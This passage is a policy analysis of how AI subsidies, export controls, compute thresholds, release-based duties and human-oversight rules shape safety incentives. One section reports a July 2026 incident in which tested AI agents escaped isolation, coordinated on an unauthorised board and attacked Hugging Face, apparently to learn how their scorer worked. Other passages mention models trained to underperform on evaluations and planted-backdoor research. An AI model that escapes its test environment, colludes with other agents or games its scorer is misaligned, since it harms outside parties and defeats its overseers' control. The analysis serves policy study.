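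The write-off gives a buyer only a modest benefit, because the company could otherwise have deducted the same cost later. Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of chips and pays tax at the federal rate of 21 percent. Deducting the full cost now saves it $210 million. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years, starting now, would produce savings worth about $181 million today at an 8 percent discount rate. The write-off is therefore equivalent to a discount of about 3 percent on the chips. A developer that makes no profit has no tax to save yet, but it may still benefit if it rents chips from a profitable cloud company that passes on some of the savings.

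Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the Western Hemisphere, exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on equipment and software. The state's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts exempt purchases at about $21.7 billion in fiscal year 2024. They reached $33.2 billion the next year, according to Holland & Knight. The exemption lasts until 2035, and companies that invest and hire enough can extend it to 2050.

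Virginia, however, taxes data centres' electricity use. *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026), by The Commonwealth Institute, describes a 2026 compromise in which legislators kept the equipment exemption but added this temporary tax, which could cost data centres up to $1.2 billion. The institute, an advocacy group that criticises the exemption, estimates that the exemption cost the state $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025. The exemption amounts to a discount of just under 6 percent on the purchases it covers. Electricity tariffs can also subsidise data centres. If regulators let a utility charge households for power lines that only a data centre needs, the data centre pays less than the full cost of its electricity.

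These rules apply to chips for safety research and chips for capability research alike. According to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*, the 2025 law also lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, including researchers' pay. A safety researcher's salary therefore gets the same tax treatment as a capability researcher's. Public computing programmes can be more selective, because officials choose who gets access. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives computing time to researchers who apply for it, and such a programme could give priority to safety projects.

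### Does a discount favour capability work?

The argument against subsidies is that cheaper computing lets developers build stronger models sooner, while safety research may depend more on people and time. The reply is that safety researchers also need chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another paper by Gan, safety research includes training models to pursue intended goals, studying their internal workings and testing them. All three compete with capability work and paying customers for the same computing power.

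Both sides could be right about some of the research, so the effect depends on how much more computing each kind of work uses when the price falls. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing for research, of which 10 go to safety, and the price drops by 20 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

| Response to the price cut | Capability computing | Safety computing | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
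| Before the cut | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Capability up 30%, safety up 10% | 117 | 11 | 8.6% |
| Both up 30% | 117 | 13 | 10% |
| Capability up 10%, safety up 30% | 99 | 13 | 11.6% |

In the second row, safety work gets more computing than before but a smaller share of the total, because the row assumes that capability work responds more to price. The assumed price elasticity (the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price) is 1.5 for capability work and 0.5 for safety work. If the two elasticities were equal, the share would not change.

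No published study appears to have measured either elasticity, though estimates would be useful. Gan cites research that puts the short-run elasticity of demand for language-model output just above one, but that figure describes customers, not researchers inside a developer. The Tax Policy Center says that equipment write-offs increase investment, particularly by small firms and firms short of cash. Frontier developers and the cloud companies that supply them are large, so they may respond less. Some of the tax breaks can't have changed anyone's decision, because they apply to spending from before the 2025 law passed. The Joint Committee on Taxation found that companies would probably claim $16 billion in such breaks, Common Dreams reports.

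A subsidy may also fail to increase the amount of computing power at first. Anthropic says in its filing that demand for computing has historically exceeded available capacity. If chip makers can't produce more this year, a tax break lets every buyer bid more for the same chips, and the sellers keep much of the benefit.

Measuring the effect would require better records from developers. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety, but it based the estimate on rough labels from a single week. According to the filing, it manages its computing as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". If developers labelled their computing consistently for a year or two, researchers could check whether the safety share fell after a price cut.

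### Why a steady safety share may not be enough

Even if the share stays at 10 percent, a larger and more capable model may be harder to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built this possibility into a model of developers racing each other. Let P be the computing a developer spends on performance and S the computing it spends on safety. Its performance is p = BP^β, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

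s = AS^α / p^θ.

A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. Doubling the computing for both safety and performance leaves the safety share unchanged but multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds improve by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16 percent when θ is 1.5.

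In Jensen and colleagues' model, when developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise a price rise does more harm by reducing safety work than good by reducing performance. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove it mathematically or test it on real companies. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models.

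They also looked at discounts for a single developer. A modest discount can increase the danger, but a large enough one puts the developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Virginia's exemption is very different from such a large discount, because it is only roughly 6 percent and is open to any data centre that qualifies.

In Gan's model, increasing both uses of computing in the example by 30 percent speeds up capability work more than safety learning. The model assumes, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also does, that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability, so capability work speeds up by 14 percent. The model also assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing and that the other half has the same diminishing returns. Safety learning therefore speeds up by about 7 percent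 if it depends on the amount of computing, and not at all if it depends on the share. Gan assumed these returns and did not estimate them from data.

The case against subsidies is therefore plausible, but no study has measured whether any tax rule, tariff or public programme has made AI less safe. Any effect may be small, because a 3 or 6 percent discount on equipment matters little to a company that is tripling its spending in a year. Several discounts together, however, could influence how many data centres get built.

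In 2026 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner each proposed taxing data-centre investment more heavily. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours immediate write-offs, objects that slower deductions would discourage such investment. Less investment could be good or bad for safety, depending on θ.

A more direct fix would be to give the tax break only to developers that use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares for safety research and for customers, though not as a condition for tax breaks. Tying the tax break to a minimum share would give developers a reason to relabel capability work as safety work. Tax officials would have great difficulty telling the two apart, because some research is both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

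### Have export controls backfired?

To slow China's progress in AI, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to the country in October 2022, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide no way to verify what buyers do with chips after a sale, detect shipments through third countries or stop a company from renting the same computing abroad.

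A rule issued on November 16, 2026, is meant to close some of these gaps. As The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold for a large amount is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also extends licensing to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

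Critics of the controls say that Chinese engineers have learned to do more with fewer chips because chips are scarce. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress in this way. If the engineers publish their methods, less careful developers elsewhere could train dangerous models more cheaply.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing, such as compressing models, after the 2022 controls. Developers also made more "forks", or copies of a software project that they can modify, around major US policy events. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese language-model projects and by 0.012 for American ones, a difference of about one extra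 copy of each Chinese project every eight weeks.

The timing fits the critics' claim, but it doesn't prove that the controls caused the change. China's government was promoting open-source software years before 2022, and developers everywhere profit from using less computing power. Jin and colleagues themselves cite a finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists faster algorithmic progress as a possible side effect of the controls, one that still needs research.

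The evidence of evasion is stronger. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department says that the five newly covered countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Renting computing power is a separate matter because it was often legal before November. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

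Smuggling and renting offset the controls, but the controls backfire only if Chinese companies end up with more computing power than they would have bought without the controls. Smuggling may still harm safety because smuggled chips are hard for inspectors to find. The new rule could make this worse if companies that used to rent chips in Malaysia turn to smugglers.

Chinese companies released many more models with downloadable weights after 2022, so the controls did not make China less open in that sense. More open models are not necessarily safer, since people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. Chinese owners do seem to have become more secretive about their supercomputers. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of Chinese systems it could add to its database had already fallen in 2021. The chip controls of October 2022 therefore can't have started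 the decline, although earlier US sanctions probably contributed. The study suggests that the later controls may have increased the secrecy, especially among owners of smuggled chips.

### Did the controls slow China, and did that help safety?

The best evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers is indirect. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits. Companies that could freely buy the best chips would have little reason to use weaker ones, rent abroad on this scale or deal with smugglers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) analyses the gap in chip performance that the rules could create. But this gap doesn't show how far the controls set back Chinese models, and nobody can observe what China would have built without them.

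Slowing China could help safety by giving leading American developers more time to test their models before a rival catches up. It could also make no difference to safety if they spend the extra time building stronger models. In Gan's model, a developer can delay each advance by up to 12 months before a rival might overtake it, but the policies Gan tested under the main assumptions use no more than 5.5 of those months. A longer lead would therefore make no difference to those policies. Gan's model leaves out how the rival would react, which may matter more.

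The controls may also make computing slightly cheaper in the United States. Chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers, at least until the company adjusts its production. For American developers, this would work like a small subsidy, with the same uncertain effect on safety.

No study has measured whether the controls changed how carefully developers in either country test their models. A useful first step would be to compare the safety tests that Chinese developers published before and after each tightening of the rules with those published by developers elsewhere that kept full access to chips.

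### What would a price ceiling on computing do?

No major law appears to set a maximum price for AI chips or rented computing. Regulated electricity tariffs come closest, because officials approve what a utility may charge. Export controls limit who can buy computing but don't set its price.

A ceiling below the market price would cause a shortage, as it did with petrol in the 1970s, and sellers would have to decide whom to serve. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a seller has 100,000 chips. At the capped price, large developers want 120,000, and universities, small companies and independent safety groups want 30,000. If the seller fills the largest orders first, the small buyers get nothing. If it cuts every order by a third, they get 20,000.

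Under a price ceiling, sellers would probably serve large developers first. Anthropic says it obtains most of its computing power through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the capacity. A seller that can't raise its price has good reason to prefer customers who commit for years or buy other products as well. An outside researcher who needs a few chips for a month to test a new model would be much less attractive to that seller. But high prices also shut out people with little money, so small safety groups might do badly with or without a ceiling.

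Developers would then have to ration the chips they did get. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company already sells customers less computing power than they would buy, to keep more for research. The filing doesn't show whether safety or capability research would lose more in a worse shortage.

If officials allocated computing power themselves and put safety testing first, companies could label other work as safety testing, as they could with a tax break. Officials' priorities might also have nothing to do with safety. For example, the November export rule exempts American companies from the new licences for the five added countries if they meet reporting requirements, so their priority depends on where they are headquartered and not on how well they test their models.

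A tax on chips would be a better way to slow capability work than a price ceiling. Both would reduce how much computing developers buy, but with a tax the government would collect the money and sellers wouldn't have to choose among buyers. The economist Charles Jones has asked whether such a tax should fund safety research. If it did, the revenue could pay for safety experiments, which the tax would make more expensive.

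## Do duties that begin at release or at a size threshold move risk elsewhere?

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Other duties begin when a developer releases a model, or fall mainly on the company that puts the model to use. Each of these boundaries gives people some reason to keep risky work where the duty doesn't apply. The safety goal is for a developer to assess what a powerful model could do, and restrict what it can access, before anyone inside or outside the company relies on it. An outsider with access to the records could check the timing by comparing the dates of the first assessment and the first use.

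### What the EU AI Act leaves until release

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models are in Article 55. According to Recital 97, the duties of general-purpose model providers should apply once the models "are placed on the market", so a developer that never offers its model to anyone else might never have to meet them.

The Act also has two exclusions for research, reproduced in ETO Agora, a collection of AI laws. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that happens before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service.

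Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a developer's own use of an unreleased model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments. The argument against coverage relies on the difference between a model and a system (a model plus the software that lets it do things). The Act covers a system once its provider puts it into service, including for the provider's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market.

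Pistillo answers with another sentence of Recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An unreleased model is of little use to engineers until they connect it to tools and company files, which makes it part of a system. On this reading, the duties begin when a developer's staff in Paris start using a coding agent built on the new model.

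But the same recital exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer whose staff use the model only in California may also have no "own use in the Union". Huijts takes the narrower view that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act. Pistillo calls the question open, so cautious and bold developers can follow different legal advice.

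The gap matters because a developer's most capable model is often one that only its employees can use. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. In September 2026 the company said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". If a model like that has a hidden flaw and helps train its successor, it could pass the flaw on without ever being released.

There is little sign that the Act makes developers hold models back. It can't explain the six months before GPT-4's release, which came in March 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. Developers also earn most of their money by releasing models, and a long delay lets rivals catch up. Once the Act covers a model, its provider must manage systemic risks over the model's whole life, including development before release. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to test early if they plan to sell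 the model, but not if they plan to keep it to themselves.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their models, so its duties apply even before release. It covers more of a model's life than EU law clearly does, but it prescribes less because each developer writes its own framework for managing these risks.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

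In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

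The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Under the EU Act, OpenAI's duties would have depended partly on whether the agents ran on a released model. The duty to manage systemic risks throughout the model's life could have applied if they did, but otherwise Article 2(8) probably excluded the test. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep this test isolated. Huijts warns that, for this reason, the Act may not cover incidents in controlled test environments. The EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms manage certain risks, would add little when the model isn't part of the platform.

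SB 53 was in force, and its duty on internal use didn't depend on release. But that duty covers only catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines on about the same scale as New York's law does. A developer could have written and followed a framework for those risks and still run a hacking test with weak isolation.

New York's law had not yet taken effect. If it had, and if the break-in counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI's 72-hour reporting period would have started around July 20, a week after the attack ended. The agents' unauthorised board might count as deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring, but the state would also have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk. A duty to monitor agents during dangerous tests would have helped Hugging Face more than a duty to report afterwards.

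The break-in is good evidence that a model can harm outsiders while it is unreleased or only being tested, but it isn't evidence that release-based duties push risk into the laboratory. OpenAI was running the kind of test that safety policy calls for, and nobody has shown that it would have isolated the agents better if the law had treated testing and release alike.

### What a release trigger protects

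Release is easy to observe, but following every experiment would require an inspector inside the company all the time. The Act is also meant to respect "freedom of science" and not undermine research (Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

That protection covers some valuable safety work, in which researchers train models to have hidden objectives or secret triggers for bad behaviour, then check whether safety training removes them. If every duty for a dangerous commercial model applied from the first day of training, these researchers would have to comply with all of them for making a model dangerous on purpose.

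Pistillo suggests borrowing from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work on less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. The law has separate rules for research aimed at developing products. A small model with a planted flaw, used only for research, looks like laboratory work, but using a powerful model to speed up the next product's training does not. Size is an imperfect guide because some pure science, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, is done on a huge scale.

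A better trigger would combine capability with access. Duties could begin when a developer first gives a powerful model the ability to change the company's code, train other models or reach outside networks. Small experiments and larger ones that are truly isolated would stay exempt. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated but were not, so a developer claiming isolation should first have to show that someone competent has tried to break out of the test environment. This trigger would be harder to check than a release date, and developers would argue about which models count as powerful.

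### Staying below a line

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations, or basic calculations (Article 51, in the text published by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX). California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10^26. Its fuller duties, like those in New York and Illinois, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

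A common rule of thumb for estimating training computation is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. DeepSeek's technical report says that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

or about a third of the EU threshold.

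A developer can stay below a threshold like this in at least three ways, one of which is to split the work among companies. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and two companies modify it in turn, each using 9 × 10^24. Each stays below the one-third limit of 10^25, but together they add 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which alone would exceed the EU threshold.

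Another is distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large one's answers. Say the large model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, producing the answers took 10^24, and training the small model on them took 3 × 10^24. The EU counts the computation spent on producing synthetic training data, so the small model's total is 4 × 10^24. If the computation used to train the large model doesn't count towards that total, the small model stays below the threshold while gaining much of the large one's skill. The developer could release only the small model and keep the large one for its own staff, in which case duties that begin at release might not apply to the large model.

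The last is to use more computation after the model is deployed, for example by letting it reason for longer or make 100 attempts and choose the best. The EU counts only computation that improves a model before deployment. DeepSeek used little training computation by frontier standards and built R1 by training V3 to reason at length. R1's published scores on several maths and programming tests were close to those of OpenAI's o1.

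That makes avoidance feasible, but DeepSeek had stronger reasons to use less computation, because it had limited access to the best chips and would have saved money under any law. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025, and attributed this to better returns from the later stages of training. Epoch had also counted more than 30 models above the 10^25 threshold by mid-2025, so the threshold was clearly not stopping the leading developers. No published study appears to show that a developer kept a model small to avoid a legal duty. There are also too few developers for clustering just below a threshold to show whether any have done so.

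The EU threshold is also flexible. A developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the heavier duties on a model below it if the model's capabilities or reach justify them. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls training computation only "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do.

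A threshold based on training operations is practical because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, and its cloud bills make a false figure hard to defend. It also spares universities and small companies almost automatically. A trigger based on test scores would track the danger more closely, but a developer could stay below it by choosing lenient tests or training the model to underperform. It makes sense to use a threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, while letting regulators add models below it that turn out to be dangerous.

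### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that regulators select companies, rather than models, for closer scrutiny. Regulators already do this in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly. In 2025, only five to ten American companies were building frontier systems, so a trigger based on yearly spending on AI research or computing could cover them all without a new threshold for each generation of models.

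Whether duties apply to models or to companies affects what a regulator can ask about. A company might follow every rule about its models but fail to notice an employee sabotaging the systems that monitor them. It might also leak a training method that lets a careless rival catch up. Neither danger is a property of a particular model. Company-based duties could also cover unreleased models and groups of small models that work together.

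Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to avoid regulating the wrong people. When California considered an earlier bill, SB 1047, critics objected that cheaper computing would gradually bring ordinary models above its threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The minimum helps exclude models that become cheap to train, but it doesn't address a dangerous system whose strength comes from how people run it.

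A spending threshold can also miss developers that pose risks and cover companies that don't. Two affiliates that each spend $600 million could stay below a $1 billion threshold unless the law counts their spending together, as SB 53 does with affiliates' revenue. A small team might build something dangerous from a model it downloaded for free. A retailer might cross the threshold by spending on software that predicts demand for shoes and poses no frontier risk, so the trigger would need to exclude such narrow systems.

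Revenue is a worse measure than spending for this purpose. A well-funded company that trains a powerful model and sells nothing has no revenue, so a revenue threshold works much like a release trigger. A law could cover any company that crosses either a spending threshold or a computation threshold, which would make it harder to avoid. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly want company-based rules to be the main approach without replacing every rule about models and uses.

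### When only the specialist has to be careful

A law can cover the right product but put the duty on the wrong company. Suppose a software firm adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. Regulating that firm seems reasonable because it knows how doctors will use the product, while the model's developer can't foresee how every hospital will use the model.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled regulation as a game between two companies, a developer and a specialist. The developer first builds a model with some level of safety. The specialist then adapts it and can make it safer, but not less safe. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue in a proportion they agree on before either invests. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, and either company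 can walk away if it would lose money.

Let s be the safety the developer provides and t the safety of the finished product. In the simplest case, revenue equals t, the companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The developer's profit is t/2 − s² and the specialist's is t/2 − (t − s)².

Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. It reaches that point after adding 0.25, however much safety the developer has already provided. Any safety the developer provides therefore makes the final product safer by the same amount and earns the developer half of the extra revenue. The developer also provides 0.25, so the product's final safety level is 0.5.

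Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds. If the developer then invests nothing in safety, the specialist has to supply all 0.4 itself. The specialist would still take part, because it earns 0.2 − 0.16, or 0.04, which is better than walking away. The developer earns 0.2, compared with 0.1875 before, so it stops investing. The product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

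| | No rule | Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist | Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety from the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the product | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

With these figures, a minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. A minimum somewhat above 0.5 makes the product safer than before, although the specialist pays for most of it.

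The last column shows why companies might welcome a strong rule on both the developer and the specialist. If they only promised each other these levels, the specialist would do better by breaking the promise and adding only 0.25 after the developer had invested its 0.5, and the developer would expect this. A law that holds both to these levels lets each invest without being exploited, and both earn more.

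Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, there is a weak safety minimum that makes the product less safe if it applies only to the specialist. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the safety added. The drop in safety can be small, as in their worked example, where a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49. In another example, one developer serves three specialists, and a rule on the specialists makes the product less safe in two of the three fields. The effect also appeared in simulations where the companies invested in performance as well as safety. A later version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* extends the warning to rules that fall "predominantly" on specialists.

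The model treats safety as one quantity that either company can supply, but a hospital software firm may be unable to repair a flaw deep inside an AI model, however much it spends. It also leaves out the lawsuits and bad publicity that real developers face, and the fact that they sell the same AI model to customers in fields without a safety rule. Developers that cut safety to exploit one regulated field could lose sales in the others. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer says that the model is "not a measure of any existing law".

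*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) uses a different model and finds no backfire. One developer again supplies the underlying AI model, but several firms compete to sell products based on it. Accidents cost these firms money, and each firm can reduce its accidents by collecting more safety data. The benefit of extra data shrinks as the total grows. The developer's data helps every firm, though less than data the firm collects itself.

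In this model, a firm that needs a certain level of safety provides whatever the developer doesn't. A legal minimum below the level firms want has no effect. A higher minimum never makes the developer invest less, and may make it invest more, because each piece of safety data the developer supplies is one the firms don't have to buy. But a very strict minimum can make the business unprofitable and drive companies out of it.

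Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the simpler cost formula in the earlier model, which also doesn't represent competition among specialists directly. The order of events probably matters too. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix their shares before the developer invests, so a developer that invests less in safety keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee afterwards, and a less safe model is worth less to the firms that buy it. Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on whether customers can tell when a model becomes less safe and respond by paying less or switching.

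Neither model has been tested against real companies' spending, and Tsoy's leaves out catastrophic risks, where the firm that buys an AI model may bear little of the harm. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing changes in developers' safety work after a rule on specialists takes effect in one field, such as medicine, but not in another. The EU Act avoids the arrangement that worries Laufer and colleagues most, because it puts duties on general-purpose developers as well as on companies that build applications. A sector regulator with authority only over specialists could get part of the same protection by requiring them to buy models from developers that publish their test results.

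### Does a human signature make a decision safer?

Many rules make the company that uses an AI system put a person in charge of the system's decisions. Article 14 of the EU Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. It also contains a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists later dates for high-risk systems among the changes. The first duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027, so nobody can yet measure Article 14's effects.

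Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argued that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) built on such work. It examined 41 policies and argued that most people can't do the oversight the policies require, because they accept bad advice from a machine and reject good advice. The policies can also make matters worse by giving officials an excuse to use a faulty system. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who signed off on its output.

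A reviewer who catches mistakes can still do harm. For example, a system might make 1,000 loan decisions and get 50 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 20 of those errors but also overturns 30 correct decisions, the bank ends up with 60 wrong decisions, all signed by a human.

Later experiments support part of Green's argument. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. When people were better than the AI at a task, however, the combination tended to beat both. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions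 too little weight.

These experiments measured accuracy, so they provide little evidence about blame, but it is easy to construct an example of the incentive. Suppose repairing a faulty lending system would cost a bank $2 million and save it $3 million in expected claims. If courts treat a clerk's approval as the real decision, and this removes $2 million of those claims, the repair saves only $1 million and the bank won't pay for it. A rule requiring such approval has this effect only if it reduces the bank's liability.

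Defenders of oversight can point out that they worry about exceptional cases rather than the average one. A person who can stop a system offers some protection against failures no test predicted, and someone refused a loan may reasonably want to argue with a human. But a person can have the power to stop a system without having to approve everything it does. An engineer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged would have needed almost 15 working weeks to read them all.

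Green would require an agency to justify using a system and show evidence that people can oversee it before the public has a say. An oversight rule could require similar evidence from companies. Airports already project fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens to test whether staff notice them. A company could likewise insert known errors into the decisions its reviewers see, then report how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. If the reviewers catch almost none of the errors, the company would have to give them more time and information or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

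## Who reviews existing rules, and how can a review avoid becoming a case for deregulation?

Governments already conduct retrospective reviews of some rules, in which officials decide whether to keep, change or repeal a rule after it has taken effect. These reviews could uncover unsafe incentives like those described in earlier sections, but officials have mostly looked for other things.

### Official reviews in the US and Europe

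In Executive Order 13563 (2011), President Obama told federal agencies to plan reviews of rules that might be "outmoded, ineffective, insufficient, or excessively burdensome". An agency could therefore conclude that a rule did too little as well as too much. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 (2025) is more one-sided because it requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal.

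The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review, within ten years, any regulation that has a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses or other small organisations. Agencies must consider complaints about the regulation, changes in technology, and any overlap or conflict with other federal rules and, as far as feasible, with state and local ones. Checking for conflicts could reveal a federal regulation that clashes with a state AI safety law, but only if the regulation affects enough small organisations to need a review.

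The European Commission uses fitness checks to examine several related laws together. Officials ask whether the laws work, what they cost, whether people still need them, whether they fit together and whether the EU adds anything that national law could not. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends that all governments systematically review important rules against clear goals. It has found in surveys that governments assess new proposals much more regularly than existing rules.

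Agency reviews would miss most of the rules discussed in earlier sections, because agencies mainly review their own regulations. Judges made negligence law, Congress wrote the Sherman Act, and the GSA put its AI clause into contracts before any formal rulemaking.

In its 2007 report *Reexamining Regulations*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that nine agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by law most often led to no change, while those that agencies chose to do led to action more often. In a 2014 report with the same main title, the GAO found that agencies had revised, clarified or removed regulatory text after more than 90 percent of the analyses they completed under Obama's order. But the agencies had chosen those rules themselves and may have picked ones they already planned to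 change. These figures don't show whether the changes made the rules work better.

Reviews don't always lead to deregulation. In April 2026 the Commission finished its first review of the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat customers and rivals. It found the law fit for purpose and left it unchanged, according to Kirkwood's *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026). A 2024 fitness check of consumer law concluded that the law was not keeping up with problems such as addictive design and "dark patterns", which are interfaces that trick people into choices. This eventually led the Commission to propose a regulation with nearly twenty new obligations in November 2026, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

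### Do the AI reviews ask about safety?

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) tells agencies to find and then revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". It also orders a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to check that they don't rely on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan calls elsewhere for research on controlling AI systems and for evaluating their security risks, but its section on existing rules doesn't tell agencies to look for rules that make AI more dangerous.

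The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked the public for examples in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). All six questions were about barriers to AI, and none asked which rules make AI less safe. The office still wrote that the benefits of AI could not come "through complete de-regulation", and it asked how to change unsuitable rules while preserving their objectives.

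| Review | What officials look for | Do they ask which rules make AI less safe? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, section on existing rules | Rules that unnecessarily hinder AI | No |
| US request for information | Barriers to developing, deploying and adopting AI | No, but people could report barriers to safety work |
| EU digital omnibus | Simpler rules and savings for businesses | Not among its stated aims |
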